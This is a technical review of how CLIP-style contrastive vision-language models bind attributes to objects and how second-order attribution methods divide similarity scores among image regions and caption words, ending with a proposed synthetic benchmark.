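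One more coordinate is enough to separate the two scenes. If red and square have the value +1 and blue and circle have the value −1, the coordinate is each object's color value times its shape value, summed over the objects. It is $1 + 1 = 2$ for the red square and blue circle, and $-1 - 1 = -2$ for the blue square and red circle. The embedding is still a sum over objects but no longer a sum over concepts, and a linear probe can now recover which color goes with which shape.

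### Probes on pretrained CLIP

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, looked for the pairing of attributes with objects in pretrained CLIP models. They generated the test scenes, so they knew the correct pairings in each one, but CLIP had learned from web data whose concept structure is unknown.

One set of scenes, rendered with CLEVR, showed two different shapes out of three (cube, sphere and cylinder), each in one of eight colours, giving 192 kinds of scene. Another set, PUG:SPARE, showed two of 12 animals in two different colours out of eight. An older set, PUG:SPAR, always put certain colours on the left and others on the right, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. PUG:SPARE removes that correlation.

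For each shape or animal, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the frozen embedding. They also gave CLIP an image with two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped, and checked which caption had the higher similarity to the image.

| Scenes | Colour probe, image embeddings | Colour probe, text embeddings | CLIP picks the correct caption |
|---|---|---|---|
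| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with a chance level of 12%, for guessing among eight colours, but this baseline is too low. If the embeddings encoded only which colours are present, a probe could still reach 50% on PUG:SPARE by picking one of the two. On CLEVR, where both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, it could reach $1/8 + 7/8 \times 1/2$, or about 56%. The probes clearly beat these figures too, so the embeddings do encode which colour belongs to which object.

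As a control, the researchers trained new encoders only to identify which colours were present. Probes for the pairing of colours with objects still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. This training did not force the encoders to discard the pairing, and they seem to have kept part of it, especially in text.

As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, text probes stayed above 80% accuracy, while image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%. Part of the drop may come from stricter scoring, because a scene with several cubes counted as correct only if the probe predicted all their colours.

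A further experiment tested whether linear classifiers on the image embeddings could detect a red sphere among red cubes and green spheres. They were more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence of binding, but a sum of concept vectors could also pass the test if it reflected how many objects had each attribute. The number of red objects equals the number of cubes unless the red sphere is present, in which case it is one higher, and a linear classifier can detect that difference. The two-object probes are better evidence because swapping the colours leaves all the counts unchanged.

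### Binding measured in bits

Accuracy depends heavily on the number of objects and the choice of wrong answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a measure that is easier to compare between datasets. Let $O$ be the list of which objects (such as "red square") are present, $F$ the list of which features (such as "red") are present, and $Z$ the model's representation. Binding information is

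$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the representation and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Some of this information may come from features alone, since an image without red cannot contain a red square. Subtracting it leaves

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

In the example with two scenes, the features are always the same, and how they are paired takes one bit to specify. A sum of concept vectors contains no information about the pairing.

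Computing $H(O \mid Z)$ directly is infeasible for a large network, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never below it. The estimate of binding information from this loss is therefore a lower bound, and a probe with lower expected loss gives a tighter bound.

Huang and colleagues generated ColorShape images from eight colours and eight shapes, with 18 coloured shapes in each image. Listing the objects in a test image takes 39.9 bits on average, of which 7.0 describe the features. They probed the summary token of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions. This token is the single vector that represents the whole image.

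| Probe | Share of all binding information found | Share found beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |

A linear probe recovered almost no information about which colour went with which shape, beyond the features themselves. A quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates of the representation together, did nearly as well as a deep network. A version of the quadratic probe that used the same "red" weights for every red object and the same "square" weights for every square lost only 2.4 bits. Much of the pairing can therefore be read out as a product of a colour part and a shape part.

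The near-perfect linear probes on CLIP are consistent with this, because those tests used a different model and scenes with two objects instead of 18. They do show how much a claim that binding is "linearly readable" depends on the scenes.

The last column of the table subtracts one lower bound from another, so it isn't a bound. But features can account for at most 7.0 of the 19.4 bits the deep network recovered, so pairing accounts for at least 12.4.

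For CLIP, the researchers varied the numbers of colours and shapes from one to seven each, which gave 49 versions of the dataset. Probes recovered a smaller share of the binding information as these numbers grew. With seven of each, they recovered 47.7%, or 56.4% for a CLIP model with higher-resolution input. These probes used the summary token and an average over image patches, so they had access to more than the embedding that CLIP compares with captions. In DINOv2, the full set of patch vectors contained 92.2% of the binding information. Most of this information is therefore still in the network, but about half of it is missing from the summary.

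### From presence to use

A probe's success does not show that the similarity score uses the pairing of attributes with objects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own measure. CLIP chooses between captions at close to chance, which is direct evidence that its score hardly uses the pairing.

Controls can rule out some uninteresting reasons for a probe's success. CLIP's larger embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe could in principle fit any labelling of 192 kinds of scene, even a random one, and accuracy on the training scenes means little. Koishigarina and colleagues guarded against memorisation by testing the probe on combinations of objects it had not seen. But each object in a test scene, such as a red cube, had nearly always appeared in training with a different partner, so the probe did not have to handle new coloured objects.

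Untrained encoders are another useful control. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* trained linear probes to rank the objects in a two-object scene above all absent ones. The study also estimated a component for each object and each concept by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, then subtracted these components and trained new probes on what was left. The table gives the accuracy for objects.

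| Encoder | Intact embedding | Concept components subtracted | Object components subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| CLIP, images | 96% | 85% | 1% |
| Untrained, text | 60% | 26% | 1% |
| Untrained, images | 71% | 66% | 0% |

An embedding that was only a sum of concepts could not exceed about 50% on scenes whose objects differ in both colour and shape, because a scene and its swapped version would get the same answer. The untrained image encoder reached 71%, so a random network already preserves some of the pairing of colour with shape, and training accounts only for the improvement from 71% to 96%.

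Subtracting the wrong objects' components left CLIP's accuracy above 90%, so the collapse in the last column does not come from subtracting just any vector of that size. Much of the collapse follows from the arithmetic, because subtracting each group's average leaves all the groups with about the same average, and a linear probe then has little left to distinguish them by. The untrained encoders' accuracy collapsed in the same way, although they had never been trained to use these components.

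The study also edited embeddings, replacing one object's component with another's and checking whether the nearest real scene was the intended one. In CLEVR images, the edit succeeded every time when the two objects had no concept in common, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or shape. In a two-dimensional version of CLEVR, the rate fell from 99% to 14%. Binding matters most when objects share concepts, so the object components are less separable than the headline figures suggest.

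All these interventions stay within one modality. To test whether the similarity score depends on which color goes with which shape, one could take the image embedding of a red square and a blue circle, replace the components for these objects with those for a blue square and a red circle, and see whether this changes which caption scores highest. For CLIP, the edit should make little difference.

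### A linear correction for the mismatch

If both encoders contain the pairing of attributes with objects but the score does not reflect it, the two encoders may store it along different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of their image and text probes and found cosine similarities of only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. They kept CLIP frozen and trained a single matrix $A$ that changes the score from $x \cdot y$ to $x \cdot Ay$, where $x$ is the image embedding and $y$ the text embedding. They trained $A$ with the contrastive loss, using colour-swapped captions as extra wrong answers.

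On test scenes, the corrected model picked the right caption 95% of the time on CLEVR, up from 58%, and 94% on PUG:SPARE, up from 50%. The similarity of the probe weights rose to 0.75 and 0.65, respectively. These results are much stronger evidence than the probes alone because the pairing now affects the corrected image-text score, although CLIP's own score still doesn't reflect it.

The matrix may also have learned each coloured object separately. CLEVR has only 24 of them and PUG:SPARE has 96, and the test scenes combined familiar ones in new ways. It is therefore unclear whether the correction would work for a red cube if training had never included one.

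A count like the one for planted shortcuts suggests why CLIP didn't learn this alignment by itself. If scenes have two objects, with ten possible colours and ten possible shapes, and captions describe both objects fully, the chance that another random caption is the colour-swapped version of a given one is 2 in 10,000. In a batch of 128, learning which colour goes with which shape would therefore lower an encoder's loss by only about 0.02. If each caption names just one object with its colour, confusing captions such as "red circle" are much more common, and learning the pairing would lower the loss by about 0.6. If captions name shapes without colours, learning the pairing wouldn't lower the loss at all.

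The correction depends in the same way on what the batch contains. On CLEVR, training it without swapped captions worked just as well. CLEVR has only 192 kinds of scene, so the swapped version of an image appears by chance in about half of all batches of 128. On ARO, a benchmark of photographs, a smaller CLIP model chose the caption with the right attributes 63% of the time. The correction raised this to 69% when training included altered captions, but only to 64% without them.

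Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, report that neither altered captions ("hard negatives") nor changes of architecture have fully solved the binding problem, and they look for the cause in the training data.

### The argument that no such space can work

*Is CLIP ideal?* goes further and argues that if a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity meets the paper's condition for recognising objects, it cannot meet the conditions for binding attributes, representing spatial relations or handling negation. If this is right, retraining or re-projecting the embeddings would not help.

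The part about binding has two steps. An image of two objects should be similar to each of them and dissimilar to everything else. The best place for its embedding is then the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length one. Next, an image of object $x$ with attribute $a$ should be close to other images of $x$ and also to the text for $a$, so its embedding is taken to be

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\, i(x) + p\, t(a)$$

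where $i$ and $t$ are image and text embeddings, $\delta$ is small and $p$ is the strength of the attribute. If $p$ is the same for both objects, adding up $x_a$ and $y_b$ gives exactly the same result as adding up $x_b$ and $y_a$.

The conclusion follows from the formula, which the conditions do not imply. The conditions are inequalities. For example, a red cube must be closer to "red" than a blue cube is. Many arrangements satisfy them, and the proof uses one in which "red" adds the same vector to every object. The paper allows for random deviations from this vector, but not for deviations that depend systematically on the object.

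Adding such a part gives a counterexample. Let every object, every colour and every coloured object have its own direction, all perpendicular, and set

$$i(\text{red cube}) = \frac{3\,v_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{red cube}}}{\sqrt{11}}$$

with the same recipe for all other coloured objects. Text embeddings for single words are the plain directions. Two-object scenes are still sums scaled to length one, as the first step requires. The conditions on objects and attributes now hold:

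- A red cube has similarity 0.82 to a blue cube and 0.09 to a red sphere, so images of the same object are closer.
- A red cube has similarity 0.30 to the word "red", and a blue cube has similarity 0.
- A red cube with a blue sphere has similarity $20/22$, or 0.91, to a blue cube with a red sphere, so the two scenes differ.

If each caption has the same embedding as its scene, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped one scores 0.91. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, this gap gives the correct caption a probability of 99.99% when the choice is between the two.

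A similar construction can handle negation. If "not $x$" is $(n - t(x))/\sqrt{2}$, where $n$ is a direction shared by all negated texts, then "cube" and "not cube" have a similarity of −0.71, "sphere" and "not cube" have 0, and "not cube" and "not sphere" have 0.5. These values satisfy the stated inequalities for object words, although the paper argues that "not $x$" must point exactly opposite to $x$, which causes a contradiction.

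The argument therefore explains why spaces fail when attributes add the same vector to every object, but it does not establish a limit on cosine similarity in general. Results on CLIP itself also count against a general limit, since linear probes could separate swapped scenes and a linear re-projection restored most of the matching accuracy.

*Is CLIP ideal?* replaces the single score with a map of similarities between words and image patches, which a small network takes as input. This remedy does not depend on the paper's proof. It fits the finding that patch vectors preserve far more of the pairing between attributes and objects than the summary vector does.

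### Training from scratch with held-out objects

A counterexample shows that a suitable space exists, but not that training finds it. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* tested whether training does so, using two transformers of about 20 million parameters each, trained from random weights. One encoded a description of a whole scene with up to two objects, and the other encoded a query naming either a single concept or a single object. Both took lists of tokens as input, so the "image" encoder received no images in the main experiments. Their embeddings had 512 dimensions, and the score was the cosine similarity between them.

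The generator held out some combinations of concepts from training. If it held out "red square", for example, the training scenes included red objects and squares but no red squares. Test scenes contained only objects with held-out combinations. To pass, a model had to score the real objects above those formed by swapping concepts between them.

Recognising single concepts in these new objects was easy. Binding needed much more varied training data:

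| Possible objects | Share of objects needed in training for reliable binding |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% |
| 2,500 or more | about 30% |
| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% |

In the largest case, accuracy rose from below chance at 30% to nearly perfect at 40%. So cosine similarity can support binding, even for objects that were not in the training data.

The training differed from CLIP's in ways that favour this result. Each query named a single object, which makes the pairing more useful than full captions do, and each batch contained deliberately swapped objects as wrong answers. Training the same models without the swaps would show whether broad coverage is enough. In a version with pixels, the scene encoder received squares with coloured borders, and the square and border each had 50 possible colours. The results were similar, including with noise and overlapping objects, but the queries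 were still tokens.

To find what rule the models had learned, the study fitted simple formulas that predict a scene's embedding from its concepts, and tested them on held-out objects as well. A sum of concept vectors predicted which concepts were present but not which objects. Adding products of concept vectors, as in the example with +1 and −1, made the predictions work for objects too. The best formula multiplied the vectors of all the concepts in both objects. Across about 500 trained models, the ones that bound held-out objects better also fitted this formula better. This correlation does not show that the networks compute such products internally.

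A product rule explains how a model can handle a new combination, because once training has fixed vectors for "red" and "square", their product is determined even if the two have never occurred together. A separate direction for every coloured object, as in the counterexample above, would satisfy the conditions but would not determine the direction for an object missing from the training data.

CLIP's embeddings did not fit any such rule. When small networks learned to predict them from lists of concepts, the predictions for held-out objects were right about 17% of the time for images and 21% for text, although single concepts were almost always right. The study concludes that CLIP combines concepts differently for each object, which would make it hard for two encoders to agree. But the image tests had only 24 to 96 possible objects to learn from, and even the models trained from scratch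 needed to see half of 400 objects. CLIP may therefore have done poorly partly because there were too few examples to find a rule.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) finds that CLIP can retrieve photographs of object combinations that never occurred in its training data, and that it does so better when the individual objects were common there. A sum of concept vectors is enough for this task, because finding a picture with a dog and a kite does not require knowing which of them is red.

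## Attributing a similarity score to regions and words

Attribution divides a single similarity score among image regions and caption words, whereas the tests with swapped captions compared whole scores. If a photograph has a high similarity to "a cat beside a dog", the attribution should show whether the word "cat" raised the score through the region containing the cat, the dog or the sofa.

### Two models with the same score

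First-order attribution gives each region and each word one number of its own. A small example shows why that isn't enough for a similarity score. Suppose region 1 of an image shows a cat and region 2 a dog, and the caption consists of the words "cat" and "dog". The image encoder turns the cat region into the vector (1, 0) and the dog region into (0, 1), then adds them up. A "straight" text encoder turns "cat" into (1, 0) and "dog" into (0, 1), while a "crossed" one does the opposite. Without scaling to length one, both models compute

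$$(1,1)\cdot(1,1) = 2$$

In both models, removing either region lowers the score from 2 to 1, and so does removing either word. Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which one could add the parts, are 0.5 for each region and word in both models. Only the contributions of pairs differ. With regions as rows and words as columns, they are

$$A_{\text{straight}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{crossed}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

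The difference matters when the input changes. For a picture of a cat alone, the crossed model scores "dog" 1 and "cat" 0.

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) describes a classification task with the same property. Each example consists of two random vectors, and the label depends on whether their dot product is positive. A linear model, which can only add separate contributions from the two vectors, was right 52.8% of the time, while a neural network was right 99.0% of the time.

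### A matrix from two encoders

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a way to compute such a matrix for any pair of differentiable encoders. Let $f(a,b) = g(a)\cdot h(b)$ be the score of image $a$ and caption $b$. The method needs a reference input without content for each encoder. They used a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$, the filler that brings short captions to a fixed length. The starting point is the part of the score that requires both the image and the caption:

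$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Because the score is a dot product, this factors into

$$\Delta = \left[g(a)-g(r_a)\right]\cdot\left[h(b)-h(r_b)\right]$$

Each bracket is the change in an embedding as the input moves from the reference to the real image or caption. If the input moves in a straight line, the chain rule divides the change in coordinate $k$ among the input features $i$:

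$$g_k(a)-g_k(r_a) = \sum_i (a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}, \qquad J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

$J^a$ is called an integrated Jacobian. It contains the average sensitivity of each embedding coordinate to each input feature along the line, and in practice one estimates it from $N$ evenly spaced points. Doing the same for the caption and multiplying the two results gives

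$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\right)(b-r_b)_j$$

An image patch and a word each have many features, so the last step adds up all the entries for each patch-word pair.

The derivation relies on the two encoders being separate. In a model that mixes image and text before computing its output, the expression for $\Delta$ would not factor.

### When the entries add up to the score

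The entries always sum to $\Delta$, apart from numerical error in the integrals. They sum to the score only if the three terms with reference inputs cancel, for instance because all three are zero. The modality gap makes this unlikely in CLIP. The offset from the earlier sections, 0.5 for images and −0.5 for captions, adds −0.25 to every similarity but disappears from both brackets if the references have it too. If the references are otherwise perpendicular to everything, the entries for a pair with a similarity of 0.3 sum to 0.55, though the ranking of captions stays the same.

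Changing the model can also make the sum exact. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) did this for models that compare two texts. It subtracted the reference's embedding from every embedding, which makes all three reference terms zero, and replaced cosine similarity with a dot product. The model then needed fine-tuning, and its best rank correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.876 to 0.859. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that the approximate attributions for unmodified models correlate sufficiently with the exact ones.

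With linear encoders, no approximation is necessary. If $g(a) = Ga$, $h(b) = Hb$ and both references are zero, the Jacobians are the constant matrices $G$ and $H$, so

$$A_{ij} = a_i\,(G^{T}H)_{ij}\,b_j, \qquad \sum_{ij}A_{ij} = a^{T}G^{T}H\,b = f(a,b)$$

In the cat and dog example, $G$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is either the identity or the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, so the formula gives the two matrices shown above.

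An older method, Interaction-CAM, is the special case with zero references and a single integration point at the actual input. It gives the same answer for linear encoders but can fail for others. Suppose an encoder's output equals its input up to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so Interaction-CAM attributes nothing to that input. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct contribution of 1.

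The number of integration points needed depends on the layer. In one of the text models of Möller and colleagues, the entries for layer 9 summed to within about 0.005 of the score with 50 points. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points for similar accuracy, and for earlier layers 2,500 were not enough. Moeller and colleagues therefore attributed CLIP's scores to the second-last layer of each encoder, with 50 points, rather than to the pixels and words. By that layer, the vector at a patch's position also contains information from other patches, so a large entry does not prove that the relevant pixels are in that patch.

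### Object boxes, deletion and insertion

To evaluate the method, Moeller and colleagues used captioned photographs in which people had drawn a box around an object mentioned in the caption. They computed the attributions between the object's name and every image patch, then measured what share of the positive attribution fell inside the box and how often the patch with the strongest attribution did.

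They also deleted patches in order of attribution while keeping the caption fixed, and recorded the area under the curve of the falling score. A small area means the method found the patches that most affect the score. Insertion adds patches in the same order, so a large area is better. The table shows results for OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches on MS COCO.

| Method | Attribution inside box (median) | Strongest patch inside box | Deletion area | Insertion area |
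|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3% | 79.0% | 16.33 | 24.43 |
| Interaction-CAM | 38.6% | 54.6% | 21.04 | 20.47 |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9% | 34.9% | 20.25 | 20.58 |
| Products of patch and word vectors, hidden layer | 29.8% | 38.1% | 20.91 | 20.60 |
| Products of patch and word vectors, output layer | 18.1% | 21.4% | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| Random order | | | 20.47 | 20.47 |

InteractionLIME fits a simple formula with one weight per pair to the scores of masked inputs. It and the other three alternatives were hardly better than a random order at finding important patches, and sometimes worse. InteractionLIME did much better with words, and on a fine-tuned OpenCLIP model it slightly outperformed integrated Jacobians in both word tests.

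Deleting patches creates images unlike any in the training data, so Moeller and colleagues also replaced an object's name in the caption with the name of another plausible object. In a small hand-annotated sample from MS COCO, the attribution between the name and the object's box fell in 95.2% of cases. With captions generated from templates, the attribution fell in 74.1% of cases, although the similarity score fell in 89.1%.

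For photographs with two different objects, the attribution between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, so wrong matches often lowered the score.

In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION, the average share of attribution inside the box ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards. The share also depended on the training data. Fine-tuning that model on MS COCO with the ordinary contrastive loss raised its median share from 49.4% to 71.1%, while OpenAI's model improved less, from 72.3% to 78.0%.

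For each of three models, the researchers sorted about 200 cases in which less than 20% of the attribution was inside the box. About half showed scenes where certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. The rest included partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, real misidentifications, and attributions that extended just past the edge of the box.

### Interactions from masked inputs

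Game theory offers another approach, which hides parts of the input and watches the score. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, call their version FIxLIP. Let $\nu(M)$ be the similarity when only the patches and words in the set $M$ are visible. FIxLIP looks for the numbers $e$ that best predict it:

$$\nu(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

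This is a least-squares regression over random masks in which each part stays visible with probability $p$. The resulting $e_{ij}$ are weighted Banzhaf interactions. At $p = 0.5$ every mask has equal weight. A higher $p$ gives more weight to masks that leave most of the image and caption visible, so the masked inputs look more like ordinary ones.

In the cat and dog example, the regression fits perfectly and recovers the same two matrices. When embeddings are scaled to length one, hiding the dog lowers the straight model's score from 1 only to 0.71, because the rescaling lengthens the cat's vector. The two regions then interact with each other as well as with the words. FIxLIP has separate terms for such effects within the image or caption, and integrated Jacobians do not. Baniecki and colleagues think this is why integrated Jacobians did worse in their deletion and insertion tests, which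 removed patches and words together.

FIxLIP needs many similarity scores, but a contrastive model can compute them quickly. Each masked image and each masked caption goes through its encoder only once, and every image-caption pair then gives a score. With 49 patches and ten words, the default settings use about 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions, which give 2.1 million scores. Reusing the encodings in this way made the computation about five times as fast overall. Nobody knows whether the weights for Shapley interactions split between image and caption in the same way, so the Shapley version could use only a sixteenth as many scores in about the same time.

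Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, estimate Shapley interactions one pair at a time. For a patch $i$, a word $j$ and a random set $S$ of other visible parts, they compute

$$\nu(S\cup\{i,j\}) - \nu(S\cup\{i\}) - \nu(S\cup\{j\}) + \nu(S)$$

which has the same form as $\Delta$. On a laptop, this took 70 seconds per image-caption pair with 128 random sets and 17.5 seconds with 32.

Integrated Jacobians do not use masks, but they require gradients and a lot of memory. Baniecki and colleagues could not run the method's published code on a 40-gigabyte GPU for CLIP with 16-pixel patches when captions had more than 24 tokens.

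The accuracy comparison uses mosaics of four ImageNet photographs, with captions that name one to four of the objects. A positive interaction counts as correct if the patch shows the named object, and a negative one if it does not. The score is the share of interactions that are correct, weighted by their size.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
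| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first-order methods fail once the caption names several objects, as the two-region example suggests. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the stated chance level of 0.25 holds for a method that spreads positive values evenly. Values with random signs would score 0.5, since a negative value is correct in three of the four photographs.

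Of the two interaction methods, integrated Jacobians were more accurate when the caption named two or more objects. FIxLIP predicted the effect of masking much better, but it is fitted to predict that effect.

### The marked object may not be the one the model uses

A box shows where people see the object. If a model has learned to match "snowboard" with snow, a correct attribution highlights the snow rather than the board. The 7% for snowboards could therefore mean that the method failed, or that it worked and the model relies on something outside the box.

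This objection applies to every comparison with boxes. Fine-tuning raised the OpenCLIP model's result by more than 20 points without any change to the attribution method, so the measure depends heavily on the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) concludes that real photographs have no well-defined true explanation, because nobody knows in advance which features a network relies on. It instead uses a generated dataset of simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Agreement with people does not establish that an attribution is true of the model, but it is a sensible goal for some purposes, such as predicting where people look. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians for that purpose.

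*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tested heatmaps on questions about CLEVR's rendered shapes, where the program specifies which objects a question concerns. But a network can answer some questions correctly by using other objects, so generated scenes alone do not establish what a correct heatmap should highlight. The heatmaps also covered only image pixels, so they could not show which word a region belonged to. *DIME* (2022) used random vectors as well as CLEVR. Each label for the random vectors depended on the sum of all entries of two vectors plus their dot product, so the right explanation had to include both separate and joint contributions.

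A better way to test attribution methods is to control what the model can learn. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as whether there is a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. In one dataset, some red circles are not to the left of a blue pentagon, so the model has to check positions. In the other, all of them are, so detecting a red circle is enough. They trained the same architecture on each dataset. A faithful method should explain the two models differently, but widely used methods failed to distinguish them.

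Those models answer questions and do not compare embeddings. No published study seems to have tested interaction attributions on a contrastive model trained from scratch on scenes with known matches between words and regions.

### A test for contrastive models

Such a test could be small. Each image is a grid of four by four cells, 13 of them empty. The other three contain a coloured disc, a black shape and a letter, in random positions. There are eight colours, eight shapes and eight letters, all chosen independently. Each caption has one colour word and one shape word. Three training sets use the same images and differ only in which caption goes with which image:

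| Training set | The colour word depends on | The shape word depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | the disc | the black shape |
| Crossed | the black shape, through a fixed code | the disc, through a fixed code |
| Shortcut | the disc | the letter, through a fixed code |

In the crossed set, for example, "red" might always mean that the image contains a square. All 64 captions are equally common in every set. Only one cell contains information about a given word, so a model that finds the right caption nearly every time must be using that cell. That cell is therefore the correct attribution for the model as well as for the scene.

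The first of two models would turn each cell and each word into a vector and add up the vectors on each side, without scaling the sums to length one. Its true matrix can be computed directly from those vectors. Integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP should both reproduce that matrix, and if either didn't, that would suggest a mistake in the code. The second model would be a pair of small transformers like those trained on the MAD digits, with one patch per cell and cosine similarity. Each batch of 64 would contain every caption once, so that each image has exactly one correct caption.

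A method succeeds on a word if that word's largest entry is in the correct cell. Picking one of the three filled cells at random succeeds a third of the time. On the straight and crossed sets, a first-order method can at best identify the two cells that matter, but it cannot match each cell to its word, so it would be right half the time. Interaction-CAM and the same encoders before training are also useful baselines.

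With an empty grid as the reference, hiding an empty cell changes nothing. There are then only eight different masked images and four different masked captions, so 12 encoder runs are enough to compute the Banzhaf interactions exactly. Any errors would come from the method, not from too few samples. Applying integrated Jacobians to both the input cells and the second-to-last layer would show how much mixing between patches matters.

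One complication is that every image contains a disc. The mere presence of a disc could raise the similarity to "square" and the presence of a letter could lower it by the same amount, with no effect on which caption wins. A comparison with an empty cell would show two large entries that don't help with matching. Interventions avoid this. Let $x'$ be the same image with a different colour of disc, and $y'$ the same caption with a different shape word. The quantity

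$$s(x,y) - s(x',y) - s(x,y') + s(x',y')$$

averaged over all alternatives, measures whether the colour of the disc affects the choice of shape word. Anything that every disc contributes cancels out, at least in the additive model. Repeating this for all three filled cells and both words gives a reference matrix measured on the model itself. All the altered images and captions are of kinds that occur in training.

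In a fourth training set, the black shape and the letter would always agree, so the data would not determine which one the model uses. The same measurement, changing the shape and the letter separately, could show whether the model uses one or both. This reference would be less certain than in the other three sets because the altered images would be new to the model, which would never have seen a square with the letter for a circle.
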